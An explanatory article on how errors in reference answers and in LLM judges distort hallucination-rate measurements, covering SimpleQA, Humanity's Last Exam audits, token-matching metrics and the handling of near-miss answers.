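# Wrong reference answers and rejected paraphrases: sources of error in LLM-judged correctness labels

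## How does an answer come to be labelled correct or hallucinated?

Large language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Researchers usually measure how often a model hallucinates by asking it a large set of short factual questions and counting the wrong answers. This requires a dataset that pairs each question with a reference answer, the answer stored as correct (many papers call it the gold answer), and a way to decide whether the model's answer agrees with it. In much recent work, a second language model, called the judge (autorater or grader in some papers), makes that decision. Its verdict becomes the answer's label, and the reported hallucination rate is calculated from these labels.

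SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions built at OpenAI, is a straightforward example of the procedure. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, illustrate its grading with a question that asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), one hired annotator wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.

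Suppose that the model under test replies "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game". A program inserts the question, the reference answer and this reply into the judge prompt, which contains fixed instructions and worked examples of each grade. The judge, a version of ChatGPT in the original set-up, returns one letter for "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Here the label is "correct". The program repeats this for every other question, and the share of answers labelled "incorrect" is the measured hallucination rate. The judge compares the reply with the reference answer, and no step checks either against a record of the match.

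### From matching words to asking a judge

Older evaluations did without a judge and compared strings of words. Two of the standard measures come from *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind a widely used reading-comprehension dataset. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, once a program has removed punctuation and articles. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats both texts as unordered bags of words and combines precision P, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the answer:

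F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (|a| + |r|)

where m is the number of shared words and |a| and |r| are the lengths of the answer and the reference answer. If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts.

The third measure, ROUGE-L, comes from *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), a package designed to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. Because word order matters, "Weghorst, Wout" has a ROUGE-L F1 of only 0.5 against the reference answer, although its token F1 is 1.

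Token F1 and ROUGE-L are scores between 0 and 1, so an evaluator has to pick a threshold to turn them into labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules in several papers on hallucination detectors, methods that try to flag false answers without using the reference answer. One paper labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3, another if it was above 0.5, and a third if it was at least 0.5.

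These choices affect the label even in the Wout Weghorst example. The ten-word reply above contains both words of the reference answer, so it scores 4/12, or 0.33, on either measure. The reply "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is wrong, because van Dijk did not score, but it gets 4/8, or 0.50, because it is shorter. With a threshold of "at least 0.5", the wrong reply passes and the right one fails. With a threshold of 0.3, both pass, though two more words of true detail would have made the right one fail.

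Even people do badly on exact match. When *SQuAD* scored one human answer to each question against the other human answers, only 77.0% matched exactly, mostly because one person had included a phrase that another had left out. The problem is much worse for chat models, which answer in whole sentences, than for systems that copy short spans out of a document. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) checked by hand how 12 systems answered 301 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by exact match when given no examples to imitate, the lowest of the twelve. By human judgement it scored 71.4%, which tied it for fourth place. The older DPR system, which extracts short spans, rose only from 45.9% to 58.8%. Exact match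 therefore misranked the systems as well as underestimating their accuracy, because its error depended on how wordy each system's answers were.

A looser string-matching rule helps only in part. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, accepted a long answer if a reference answer appeared anywhere inside it. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT with GPT-4 scored 61.8% by this rule and 78.8% by human judgement. The rule rejects "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010", and it would wrongly accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" if the reference named only one of them.

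Comparisons with other methods favour LLM judges. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3, and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human labels on 200 answers. Agreement with the human labels was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so neither figure describes an ordinary batch of answers, but the gap is large. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that a language model given a reference answer was more accurate than both multiple-choice tests and a judge with no reference answer.

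Some papers still use word matching. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) labels SQuAD answers correct if their token F1 is above 50 out of 100, and uses a judge that replies yes or no for three other datasets. On two of its datasets, *NeuroActiSep* (2026) applies a string match first, then uses a judge to re-examine only the answers that failed to match. The judge can therefore correct the label of a right answer that failed to match, but not that of a wrong answer that matched.

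### SimpleQA's three grades and the choice of denominator

Many judges return only yes or no. SimpleQA's judge can also label an answer "not attempted", because admitting ignorance is not hallucinating. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with hedging. For example, if the reference answer is Wout Weghorst, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored ..." is incorrect. An answer is not attempted if it neither fully contains the reference answer nor contradicts it. Examples are "I don't know" and an answer that names one of Barack Obama's two daughters but expresses uncertainty about the other.

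From these grades Wei and colleagues compute two shares. Overall correct is the number of correct answers divided by all questions. Correct given attempted is the same number divided by the questions that the model attempted, that is, by correct plus incorrect answers. Their harmonic mean is the F-score. If c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted answers,

F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

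Papers often call this score F1, but it summarises a whole test, whereas the token F1 of the previous section compares two strings of words. The score is still in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) kept the grades and metrics for its cleaned set of 1,000 questions, and *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, uses that set and the same metric in its evaluations.

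None of these numbers is a hallucination rate, but one can be calculated from the grades by choosing a denominator. The table shows results for four of the models that Wei and colleagues tested. The second-to-last column is calculated from the three grades.

| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect, of all questions (%) | Incorrect, of attempted questions (%) | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
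| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 79.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 55.5 | 35.0 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 53.0 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 38.4 |

Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the four models over all questions but the highest over attempted ones, because it declined three questions in four and was wrong on most of the rest. GPT-4o almost never declined, so its two rates are nearly the same. A similar reversal occurs among the stronger models that Haas and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4 was wrong on 16.3% of all questions and 45.9% of those it attempted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 43.6% of all questions and 44.1% of those it attempted.

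A user can estimate how often a query will end in a false answer from the share of all questions, and how far to trust an answer the model does give from the share of attempted questions. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a third convention, which treats a refusal as a hallucination. If every not-attempted answer were counted that way, Claude 3 Haiku's rate would be 94.9%. A hallucination rate is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without its denominator when a model abstains often.

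One weakness of the F-score, which Wei and colleagues point out, is that it rewards guessing. An abstention adds 1 to the denominator of the formula and any answer adds 2, but a right answer also adds 2 to the numerator. They show that a guess with at least an even chance of being right always raises the expected score. The same algebra gives a lower threshold of roughly half the current F-score, which means a guess by o1-preview raises its expected score if the chance of being right exceeds about 22%. As an alternative, they suggest a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. With p = 9, a model must get more than 90% of its attempted answers right to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did.

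### False rejection and false acceptance

None of these figures is corrected for labelling errors, which are of two kinds. A false rejection is a correct answer labelled "incorrect", and its rate among correct answers is α. A false acceptance is an incorrect answer labelled "correct", and its rate among incorrect answers is β. False rejections raise the measured hallucination rate, and false acceptances lower it.

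These names are less common than "false positive" and "false negative", but the common names are easy to misread here because researchers disagree about which class is positive. Valjakka and colleagues treat "hallucinated" as positive, as work on detectors tends to do. Their false positive is a correct answer labelled "hallucinated", their false-positive rate is α, and their false-negative rate is β. Wang and colleagues treat "correct" as positive, so their false positive is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepted. Wei and colleagues also treat "correct" as positive. They examined 56 human answers that SimpleQA's judge had rejected and called the fifteen unjust rejections false negatives, which Valjakka and colleagues would call false positives.

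The meanings of precision and recall depend on which class counts as positive, which makes them easy to confuse. The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports high recall and very low precision for ROUGE, which matches the paper's results (recall 0.957, precision 0.401, with "hallucinated" as the positive class). A later paragraph in the paper instead describes ROUGE as having high precision but failing to detect many hallucinations. Readers need to check which class a paper counts as positive before using its error rates.

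### Reference errors and judge errors

A false rejection or a false acceptance can come from either a reference error or a judge error. A reference error is a fault in the dataset: the reference answer is wrong, outdated, incomplete or wrongly precise, or the question has no single answer. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA questions have such errors. A judge error is a verdict that the question and reference answer do not support, assuming both are sound. The table shows these cases for the football question, using an invented dataset in which the reference answer is Virgil van Dijk.

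| Stored reference answer | Model's answer | Judge's verdict | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weghorst (sound) | Weghorst | Correct | Yes |
| Weghorst (sound) | Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals | Incorrect (judge error) | No: false rejection |
| Weghorst (sound) | Van Dijk | Correct (judge error) | No: false acceptance |
| Van Dijk (wrong) | Weghorst | Incorrect | No: false rejection |
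| Van Dijk (wrong) | Van Dijk | Correct | No: false acceptance |
| Van Dijk (wrong) | Memphis Depay | Incorrect | Yes, although the reference answer is wrong |
| Van Dijk (wrong) | Weghorst | Correct (judge error) | Yes: the two errors cancel |

In the last row, the judge departs from its instructions and the label is correct. This can happen when the judge relies on what it learned in training instead of on the reference answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that a GPT-3.5 judge did this when it accepted a model's answer that Bidhan Chandra Roy was the first chief minister of West Bengal, although the reference answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh. The reference answer was correct, so this was a false acceptance. If the reference answer had been wrong and the model's answer correct, the same behaviour would have produced a correct label.

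Errors involving incomplete reference answers are harder to attribute. In an example from Kamalloo and colleagues, the reference answer for Beijing's previous name is "Peking" and the model answers "Jicheng". Both are right. A judge that rejects "Jicheng" has compared the two names faithfully, so the fault lies in the dataset, though a better-informed judge might have accepted the answer. The rejection in the second row of the table is hard to classify for a different reason. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether the evaluator requires the reference answer to support every detail or only requires that no detail be false.

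The distinction also affects which errors a human check of the labels can reveal. Wang and colleagues left some factually wrong reference answers in their data and had their human annotators judge by them, so their comparison of judges with humans measures judge error but does not detect those reference errors. Kamalloo and colleagues gave their annotators only a question and an answer, did not tell them whether the answer came from a model or from the dataset, and let them use a search engine. The gap they found between exact match and human judgement therefore includes every correct answer that the dataset did not list. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators started from the reference answer and consulted outside sources only when it did not settle the matter, so a wrong reference answer that seemed to settle it could make the human label wrong too.

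## How do wrong reference answers get into QA datasets, and how common are they?

Many reference errors come from a change in how researchers use the datasets. Question-answering (QA) datasets from 2016 to 2019 mostly tested whether a system could find an answer in a text. Researchers later began to ask the same questions without the text, to test what a language model knows. A question that has one clear answer when paired with a paragraph may have several without it.

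Four of these datasets are still common in hallucination research. For SQuAD, crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions that a phrase in the paragraph answers. For HotpotQA, they wrote questions that require combining information from two Wikipedia articles. For Natural Questions, annotators marked an answer to each search query on a Wikipedia page from the search results. TriviaQA's questions and answers come from quiz websites, and its supporting documents were collected afterwards. Valjakka and colleagues drew two thirds of their 300 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses reference answers from both datasets and a variant of Natural Questions to label its models' answers.

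### Kinds of reference error

The simplest reference error is a false answer. Natural Questions gives "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the K'iche' are a Maya people who live mainly in Guatemala. Annotators could easily make such errors because they looked for an answer on one page and did not have to check it against other pages.

Some reference answers were correct when they were recorded but later became outdated. People who type a query into a search engine usually want the current answer and seldom give a date, while Natural Questions keeps the answer that Wikipedia gave when the annotators looked. Wei and colleagues give an example from the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, where the answer to "who is Meredith's partner" may change with a new season, so SimpleQA's writers had to name the season. The correct answer can also depend on location. *MisleadQA* (2026),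 a test of how models cope with misleading context, takes 183 time-dependent items and 184 location-dependent items from SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them.

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, and the dataset stores the answer to only one. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could correctly be answered with Chicago or with the name of the law firm. SimpleQA's writers therefore had to ask "which city" or "which company". Even so, Wei and colleagues later found a SimpleQA question about the distance between two cities that did not specify driving or flying. If the annotators meant driving distance, a model that gives the flying distance is marked wrong. SQuAD questions are prone to this ambiguity because their writers were looking at a paragraph that made the intended reading clear.

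Reputable sources can disagree on the answer even when a question is clear. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Presumably only one date is true, but the dataset stores the date its annotators chose, and a model that learned the other from a reputable website is labeled incorrect.

In other cases the stored answer is correct but is not the only correct one. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a question about the year has two right answers. According to *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, TriviaQA supplies official aliases for its answers, while HotpotQA and the Natural Questions variant have a single reference string per question. But aliases are other names for the same thing, so they help when a model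 uses a person's nickname, not when it gives the other year.

Finally, the reference answer may be more or less precise than the question requires. Haas and colleagues found SimpleQA questions that ask for a month and year, or for a full date, where the stored date was too specific or not specific enough. Under SimpleQA's definitions, if the question asks for a month and year but the dataset stores a full date, an answer with the right month and year counts as "not attempted" rather than correct or a hallucination, because it neither fully states the reference answer nor contradicts it. If instead the question asks for a full date but the dataset stores only the year, an answer with the right year and the wrong day counts as "correct", because it fully contains the reference answer. Dates make up 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers, so both faults could affect many questions.

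### SimpleQA's own quality check

SimpleQA's builders had rules against most of these faults. Each writer had to link to a page that supports the answer. ChatGPT classifiers screened the questions for missing units, answers that change over time and multiple answers, and sent suspicious questions back for revision. The second annotator also judged whether each question had a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. The builders dropped any question that failed either check and required sources from at least two different websites.

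One rule made wrong reference answers more likely. Writers saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if they judged at least one of them wrong. A writer who had misread a source would therefore mark correct model answers as wrong and keep the question. The second annotator should have caught most of these cases, but probably not those in which both people relied on the same mistaken page. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

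To see how many faults remained, the builders gave a random sample of 1,000 questions to a third annotator. The ChatGPT judge found that 944 of the answers matched the reference answer and 56 did not. Wei and colleagues then read all 56:

| Reason for the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The third annotator's answer was incomplete | 7 |
| The third annotator contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
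| The question or reference answer was faulty | 28 |

OpenAI's estimate of about 3% comes from the 28 faulty questions, which are 2.8% of the sample. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 120 of its questions are faulty. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 2% and 4%.

This estimate covers only the faults that made the third annotator disagree. It misses ambiguous questions that all three people read the same way, and questions for which all three copied the same error from Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues also point out that they read only the third annotator's answers that the judge rejected, and so assumed that it never accepted a wrong one. The true share of faulty questions is therefore probably somewhat above 2.8%.

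The share of *false* reference answers may be lower, however. The most common faults among the 28 were ambiguous questions, conflicting sources and questions with more than one right answer. In many of these cases the stored answer is defensible, as 2014 is for Lennon's car. A model that gives the stored answer is then rightly marked "correct", and the label is wrong only for a model that gives the other right answer.

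An audit's error rate can also be low because the auditors chose not to check for some kinds of error. Six annotators examined 150 of the 959 main items in *MisleadQA*, checking only whether each text followed the intended construction, and passed 149. They assumed that the facts from the source datasets were correct, so they would have passed an item with a wrong reference answer taken from SituatedQA.

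### Why SimpleQA Verified lost 12% of its questions

Haas and colleagues looked for source conflicts in SimpleQA when they built SimpleQA Verified, and they removed a much larger share of questions. They had already cut the dataset to 1,218 questions for other reasons. They compared the pages that SimpleQA's annotators had cited with what several language models found through web search, and treated numeric answers separately.

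Among questions with non-numeric answers, the first step removed those that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources pointed to more than one answer, which left 1,117 questions in total. In the second step, a language model that could run code checked whether every source for a numeric answer gave a figure within 5% of the stored one. Removing the questions that failed left 1,073. The two steps together removed 145 questions, or 11.9%.

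OpenAI's 3% and the roughly fourfold higher figure from Haas and colleagues come from differently selected questions, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong by that factor. OpenAI drew its 1,000 questions at random from the finished dataset. Haas and colleagues' 1,218 were what remained after several rounds of selection, most of which favoured hard questions. When choosing among questions that shared a source or resembled each other, and when balancing topics and answer types, they preferred to keep questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This selection tends to retain faulty questions, because three good models are especially likely to be marked wrong together if the reference answer is wrong.

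The two teams also counted different things. OpenAI counted a fault when it showed up in a person's answer and the researchers then confirmed it. Haas and colleagues removed a numeric question whenever any source differed too much from the stored answer, even if the stored answer was right and the source was wrong. Suppose a dataset correctly gives a town's population as 10,000. One web page with the figure 10,600, or one search model that misreads a table, is enough to remove the question. Other choices lowered their count. They corrected answers where they could, and the 145 do not include corrected questions. The 5% margin also lets some false figures through. If the town really has 10,400 inhabitants, a stored answer of 10,000 stays in the dataset.

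Even if none of the 3,108 questions that Haas and colleagues had discarded earlier were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, the 145 questions would still make up 3.4% of the 4,326 in SimpleQA. Some of the discarded questions almost certainly had such problems too, so the share of SimpleQA questions that would fail this broader test is almost certainly between 3.4% and 11.9%.

Haas and colleagues suspect that poor incentives for annotators caused many of SimpleQA's problems. For example, the dataset contains 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, which suggests that someone worked through a list. This can repeat the same error across many questions. The founding of a town and its legal creation as a municipality may be centuries apart, and a writer who confuses the two for one town is likely to do so for the next.

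### Humanity's Last Exam

The highest error estimates come from a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level, from nearly 1,000 subject experts. Phan and colleagues treat the models' confident wrong answers as a sign of hallucination, although HLE is not primarily a test of it. About three quarters of the questions require a short answer, which a judge grades, and the rest are multiple choice.

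HLE's organisers selected for model failure even more strictly than SimpleQA's did. Contributors had to test each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human review. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this filter. A question with a wrong reference answer could pass easily, because a model that answered correctly would be counted as failing. Contributors were also competing for prizes of $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

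FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, noticed the resulting errors when it tested one of its agents on the exam. One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant US pharmacy standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, while ampoules must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found slides online that could have misled the contributor.

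The reference answer to another question is that oganesson was the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of the element have ever existed, that theory predicts it is a solid, not a gas, and that published lists of the noble gases in terrestrial matter omit it. It blamed the practice of selecting questions that models fail, which rewards trick questions.

*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) summarises FutureHouse's audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. The organisers responded with their own review, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later checked the entire exam. The table compares these audits with the two checks of SimpleQA.

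| Audit | Questions examined | Who checked | What counted as a fault | Share of questions examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1,000 SimpleQA questions, chosen at random | A third annotator, then the researchers | A real fault behind a mismatch with the third annotator's answer | 2.8% |
| Haas and colleagues | 1,218 SimpleQA questions, mostly selected for difficulty | Models with web search and the researchers | Ambiguity or conflicting sources | 11.9% |
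| FutureHouse | 321 HLE questions in chemistry and biology | A literature-search agent and outside experts | Peer-reviewed evidence against the answer | About 29% |
| HLE's organisers | A subset of HLE in biology, chemistry and health | Expert reviewers | Disagreement among the experts | About 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 HLE questions | Outside experts, models and in-house experts | A repairable fault in the question, the answer or the worked solution | 45.7%, with another 27.6% uncertain |

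All five shares are of the questions examined, whether or not a model had answered them correctly.

FutureHouse and the organisers reached different figures partly because they used different rules for flagging a question. The organisers calculated that their figure would rise from 18% to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method. More than half of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% would then come from how many experts have to object. FutureHouse's categories also leave room for judgement. Ríos reports that the literature supported about 50% of the answers and directly contradicted about 30%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

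Zhai and colleagues approved only 668 questions, or 26.7%, without changes, but this does not mean that 73% of the reference answers are wrong. In the first stage of their review, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several leading models attempted each question up to eight times. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and approved a question only if they saw no serious ambiguity. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and the in-house experts decided on the final versions, producing 1,143 revised questions.

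The other 689 questions remained uncertain, many of them because the auditors could not verify them, not because they had found an error. The second stage focused on five fields in which experts can reproduce an answer, such as mathematics and chemistry. In engineering and the humanities, between two thirds and three quarters of the answers that failed the first stage were labeled "uncertain". The 1,143 revised questions include some whose only fault was in the worked solution, which is never given to the judge.

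The results that Zhai and colleagues report for individual models allow a better estimate of the faults that affect labels. They tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, and reported separate results for those in which they had changed the question or the answer. A model's score on the unchanged questions should stay about the same, so its gain on the whole set should equal its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the whole set and 38.04 points on the changed questions:

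share changed ≈ 9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 0.26

The results for four of the other six models also give 26%, and those for the remaining two give 24% and 29%. The auditors therefore changed the question or the reference answer in about a quarter of the text-only exam. This is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, but the two figures measure different things. The auditors' changes include fixes to notation and formatting, and the estimate excludes any errors among the uncertain questions.

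The changes may also favor the models, because the models' answers helped the auditors find suspicious questions and models proposed some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the auditors were less likely to notice a wrong reference answer if the models gave the same answer than if they contradicted it.

HLE and SimpleQA have different kinds of faults. Among the HLE defects that Zhai and colleagues attributed to the answer itself, plainly incorrect answers were the largest group in every field, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. The other answers were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. In SimpleQA, ambiguity and conflicting sources were more prominent. This is probably partly because a second person independently answered every SimpleQA question, which filters out one person's mistakes but not ambiguous questions that both people happen to read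 the same way. HLE's reviewers instead saw the contributor's answer and judged whether it looked sound.

Even an answer called "plainly incorrect" may be correct under another reading of the question. One of Zhai and colleagues' examples concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes the next words of a text and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The reference answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the algorithm's theoretical rate. An engineer who ran the test might well get the original answer, so the fault arguably lies as much in the question as in the answer, because the question does not say whether it is about theory or practice.

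Other questions had no correct answer as written. One chemistry question about a protein complex gave incorrect molecular masses, so no solution could satisfy its conditions until the auditors corrected them. A model that pointed out the error would have been right, but it would have received no credit whatever the reference answer was.

Faulty references usually make up a larger share of the items that a judge labels "incorrect" than of the whole dataset, but none of these audits measures that share. On the original exam, GPT-5.2 answered 33.4% of all text-only questions correctly, but only 14.4% of those whose question or answer Zhai and colleagues later changed. The faulty questions therefore made up a larger share of its apparent errors than of the exam.

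## Which correct answers do judges mark wrong?

A judge can ignore most harmless differences in wording, but it has more trouble with answers that are close in meaning to the reference answer but not identical to it. Some of these answers are correct and others are wrong, so a judge that rejects them all will mark some correct answers wrong, while accepting them all would produce false acceptances.

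### An answer may add information but not lose any

To grade near misses consistently, an evaluator needs a definition of when one answer can stand in for another. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give one for reading comprehension, where a passage comes with each question. A model's answer is good enough to replace the reference answer if it meets two conditions:

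1. It contains at least the relevant information in the reference answer, given the question and the passage.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous information.

Whether two answers count as equivalent can depend on which one is the reference. One SQuAD question asks what, other than many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The reference answer is "infrequent rain", so the answer "rain" fails because it omits "infrequent". If the reference were "rain", the answer "infrequent rain" would pass because it adds relevant information. Token F1 is 0.67 in both cases because its formula treats the two texts alike.

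The question determines which information is relevant. If the question asks what types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question already mentions teachers. It could not if the question were "Who is retiring?"

Bulian and colleagues had people apply the definition to model answers that did not exactly match the reference answer. The raters first decided whether the two answers were completely different. If they were not, the raters decided whether the model's answer conveyed at least as much as the reference, without important omissions or misleading additions. They accepted 55% of the model answers. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, so most of these decisions don't depend on who the rater is.

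The definition is stricter than factual correctness in one respect because it compares an answer with the reference answer. "1961" correctly answers when Barack Obama was born, but it loses information if the reference answer is "August 4, 1961". The second condition is also open to interpretation, and a judge prompted to apply it strictly can penalise true elaborations.

### Eight kinds of near miss

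*CFMatch* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) adapted rules for acceptable answers from US quiz tournaments and the television show *Jeopardy!*. The table combines some of its examples with others from Bulian and colleagues, Haas and colleagues, and *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024). The source of each example treats the answer shown as correct. The last column gives a test for telling that answer apart from similar wrong answers.

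| Kind | Question | Reference answer | Model's answer | The answer is correct if ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name variant | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | it identifies the same person or thing and no other |
| Synonym | What is the primary source of energy for the Earth? | Solar radiation from sun | Solar energy from sun | it means the same in reply to this question |
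| Fuller or shorter phrasing | What types of teachers are retiring the most? | Secondary school teachers | Secondary school | the question supplies any essential words that it omits, and any words it adds are true |
| Coarser or finer date or place | Where is the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama? | Barbican Centre | London | it is true, as precise as the question requires, and not trivial |
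| One item from an open list | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA Championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | the question asks for an example, and the item belongs on the list |
| Hedged answer | What are the names of Barack Obama's children? | Malia and Sasha | Probably Malia and Sasha, but I would have to check | it settles on one answer, and that answer is right |
| Corrected premise | Who was governor of Assam from 16 February 1949 to 27 May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who served until 27 May 1950 | it still answers what the question asked, and the correction is true |
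| Approximate number | How many UN Volunteers served in 2019? | 8,282 | 8,333 | the difference is within a margin that suits the quantity |

The hedged answer, the UN question and the reply about Assam are shortened here. Several of these tests require knowledge that the reference answer does not contain. A judge can tell from the names and the question that Kate and Katherine Maria Mulgrew are the same person, but it cannot work out from "2015, 2017" that the Warriors also won in 2022.

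### Names, synonyms and phrasing

Evaluators differ in how much error they forgive in a name. Haas and colleagues prompt their judge to accept misspelt names of people if it is clear who is meant. Li and colleagues reject "Department of Mobile Vehicles" for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the office that issues state identity cards, although almost all readers would know which office was meant.

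Related organisations are a bigger problem because they often share most of a name. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a question about which team is nicknamed the "Black Caps". The reference answer is the New Zealand national cricket team, and the model answered "New Zealand Cricket", the name of the sport's governing body. Human annotators accepted the answer, but a judge that saw only the reference answers rejected it.

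A dataset can make judging easier by listing aliases, but the lists contain mistakes. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examined TriviaQA questions on which several judges disagreed. Most of the 15 worst cases had obvious labelling problems, such as lists that mixed correct aliases with wrong ones.

General similarity of meaning is a poor test of whether two words are synonyms, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. Bulian and colleagues trained a small model, BEM, to predict their raters' decisions. When Li and colleagues tried BEM on a different reading-comprehension dataset, it treated "more" and "less" as equivalent, as well as "Wednesday" and "Thursday". It disagreed with human judgement on 702 of 1,688 answers.

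Researchers who test judges can also mistake a change of meaning for a synonym. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced words in students' answers with supposed synonyms to see whether the judge's verdicts would change. For the reference answer "The motor will run", the judge accepted "The motor will go on" but rejected "The alarm will go off". The paper discusses the rejection under false negatives but acknowledges that the substitution changed the meaning, so the judge was right to reject the answer.

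*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) avoids such decisions by forbidding its judges to accept synonyms. The judges may overlook only differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing. Each reference list must therefore include every valid synonym. During development, the researchers discovered that some lists were incomplete when many models consistently gave the same unlisted word.

Answers that are shorter than the reference cause more disagreement than synonyms do. If the dataset stores "Scottish physician Alexander Fleming" as the discoverer of penicillin, "Alexander Fleming" is still correct because the name alone identifies him. But shortening "The Late Late Show with James Corden" to "The Late Show" makes the answer wrong, because that is the name of another programme.

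Between these cases, the verdict can depend on the evaluator's rule. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) asked for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey and counted "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as wrong because three of the names lack numbers. GPT-4 marked only 33.9% of such underspecified answers as wrong, and Llama-3 70B only 23.3%, which they took as a weakness of the judges. But only one Edward, one Mary and one Elizabeth were Tudor monarchs, so the names are clear without numbers. Haas and colleagues tell their judge not to punish an answer for omitting what the question makes clear, so they would presumably accept this one. Part of the judges' apparent leniency may therefore come from the strictness of the human labels.

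In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, the disagreement ran the other way. The judge rejected some answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific, while human raters accepted them. Of all the answers, 61.2% were correct according to both the judge and the humans, and the judge wrongly rejected another 10.8%. The false-rejection rate among correct answers was therefore

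α = 10.8 / (61.2 + 10.8) = 15%

while the false-acceptance rate β was only about 3%. The overall agreement of 88.3% conceals this imbalance.

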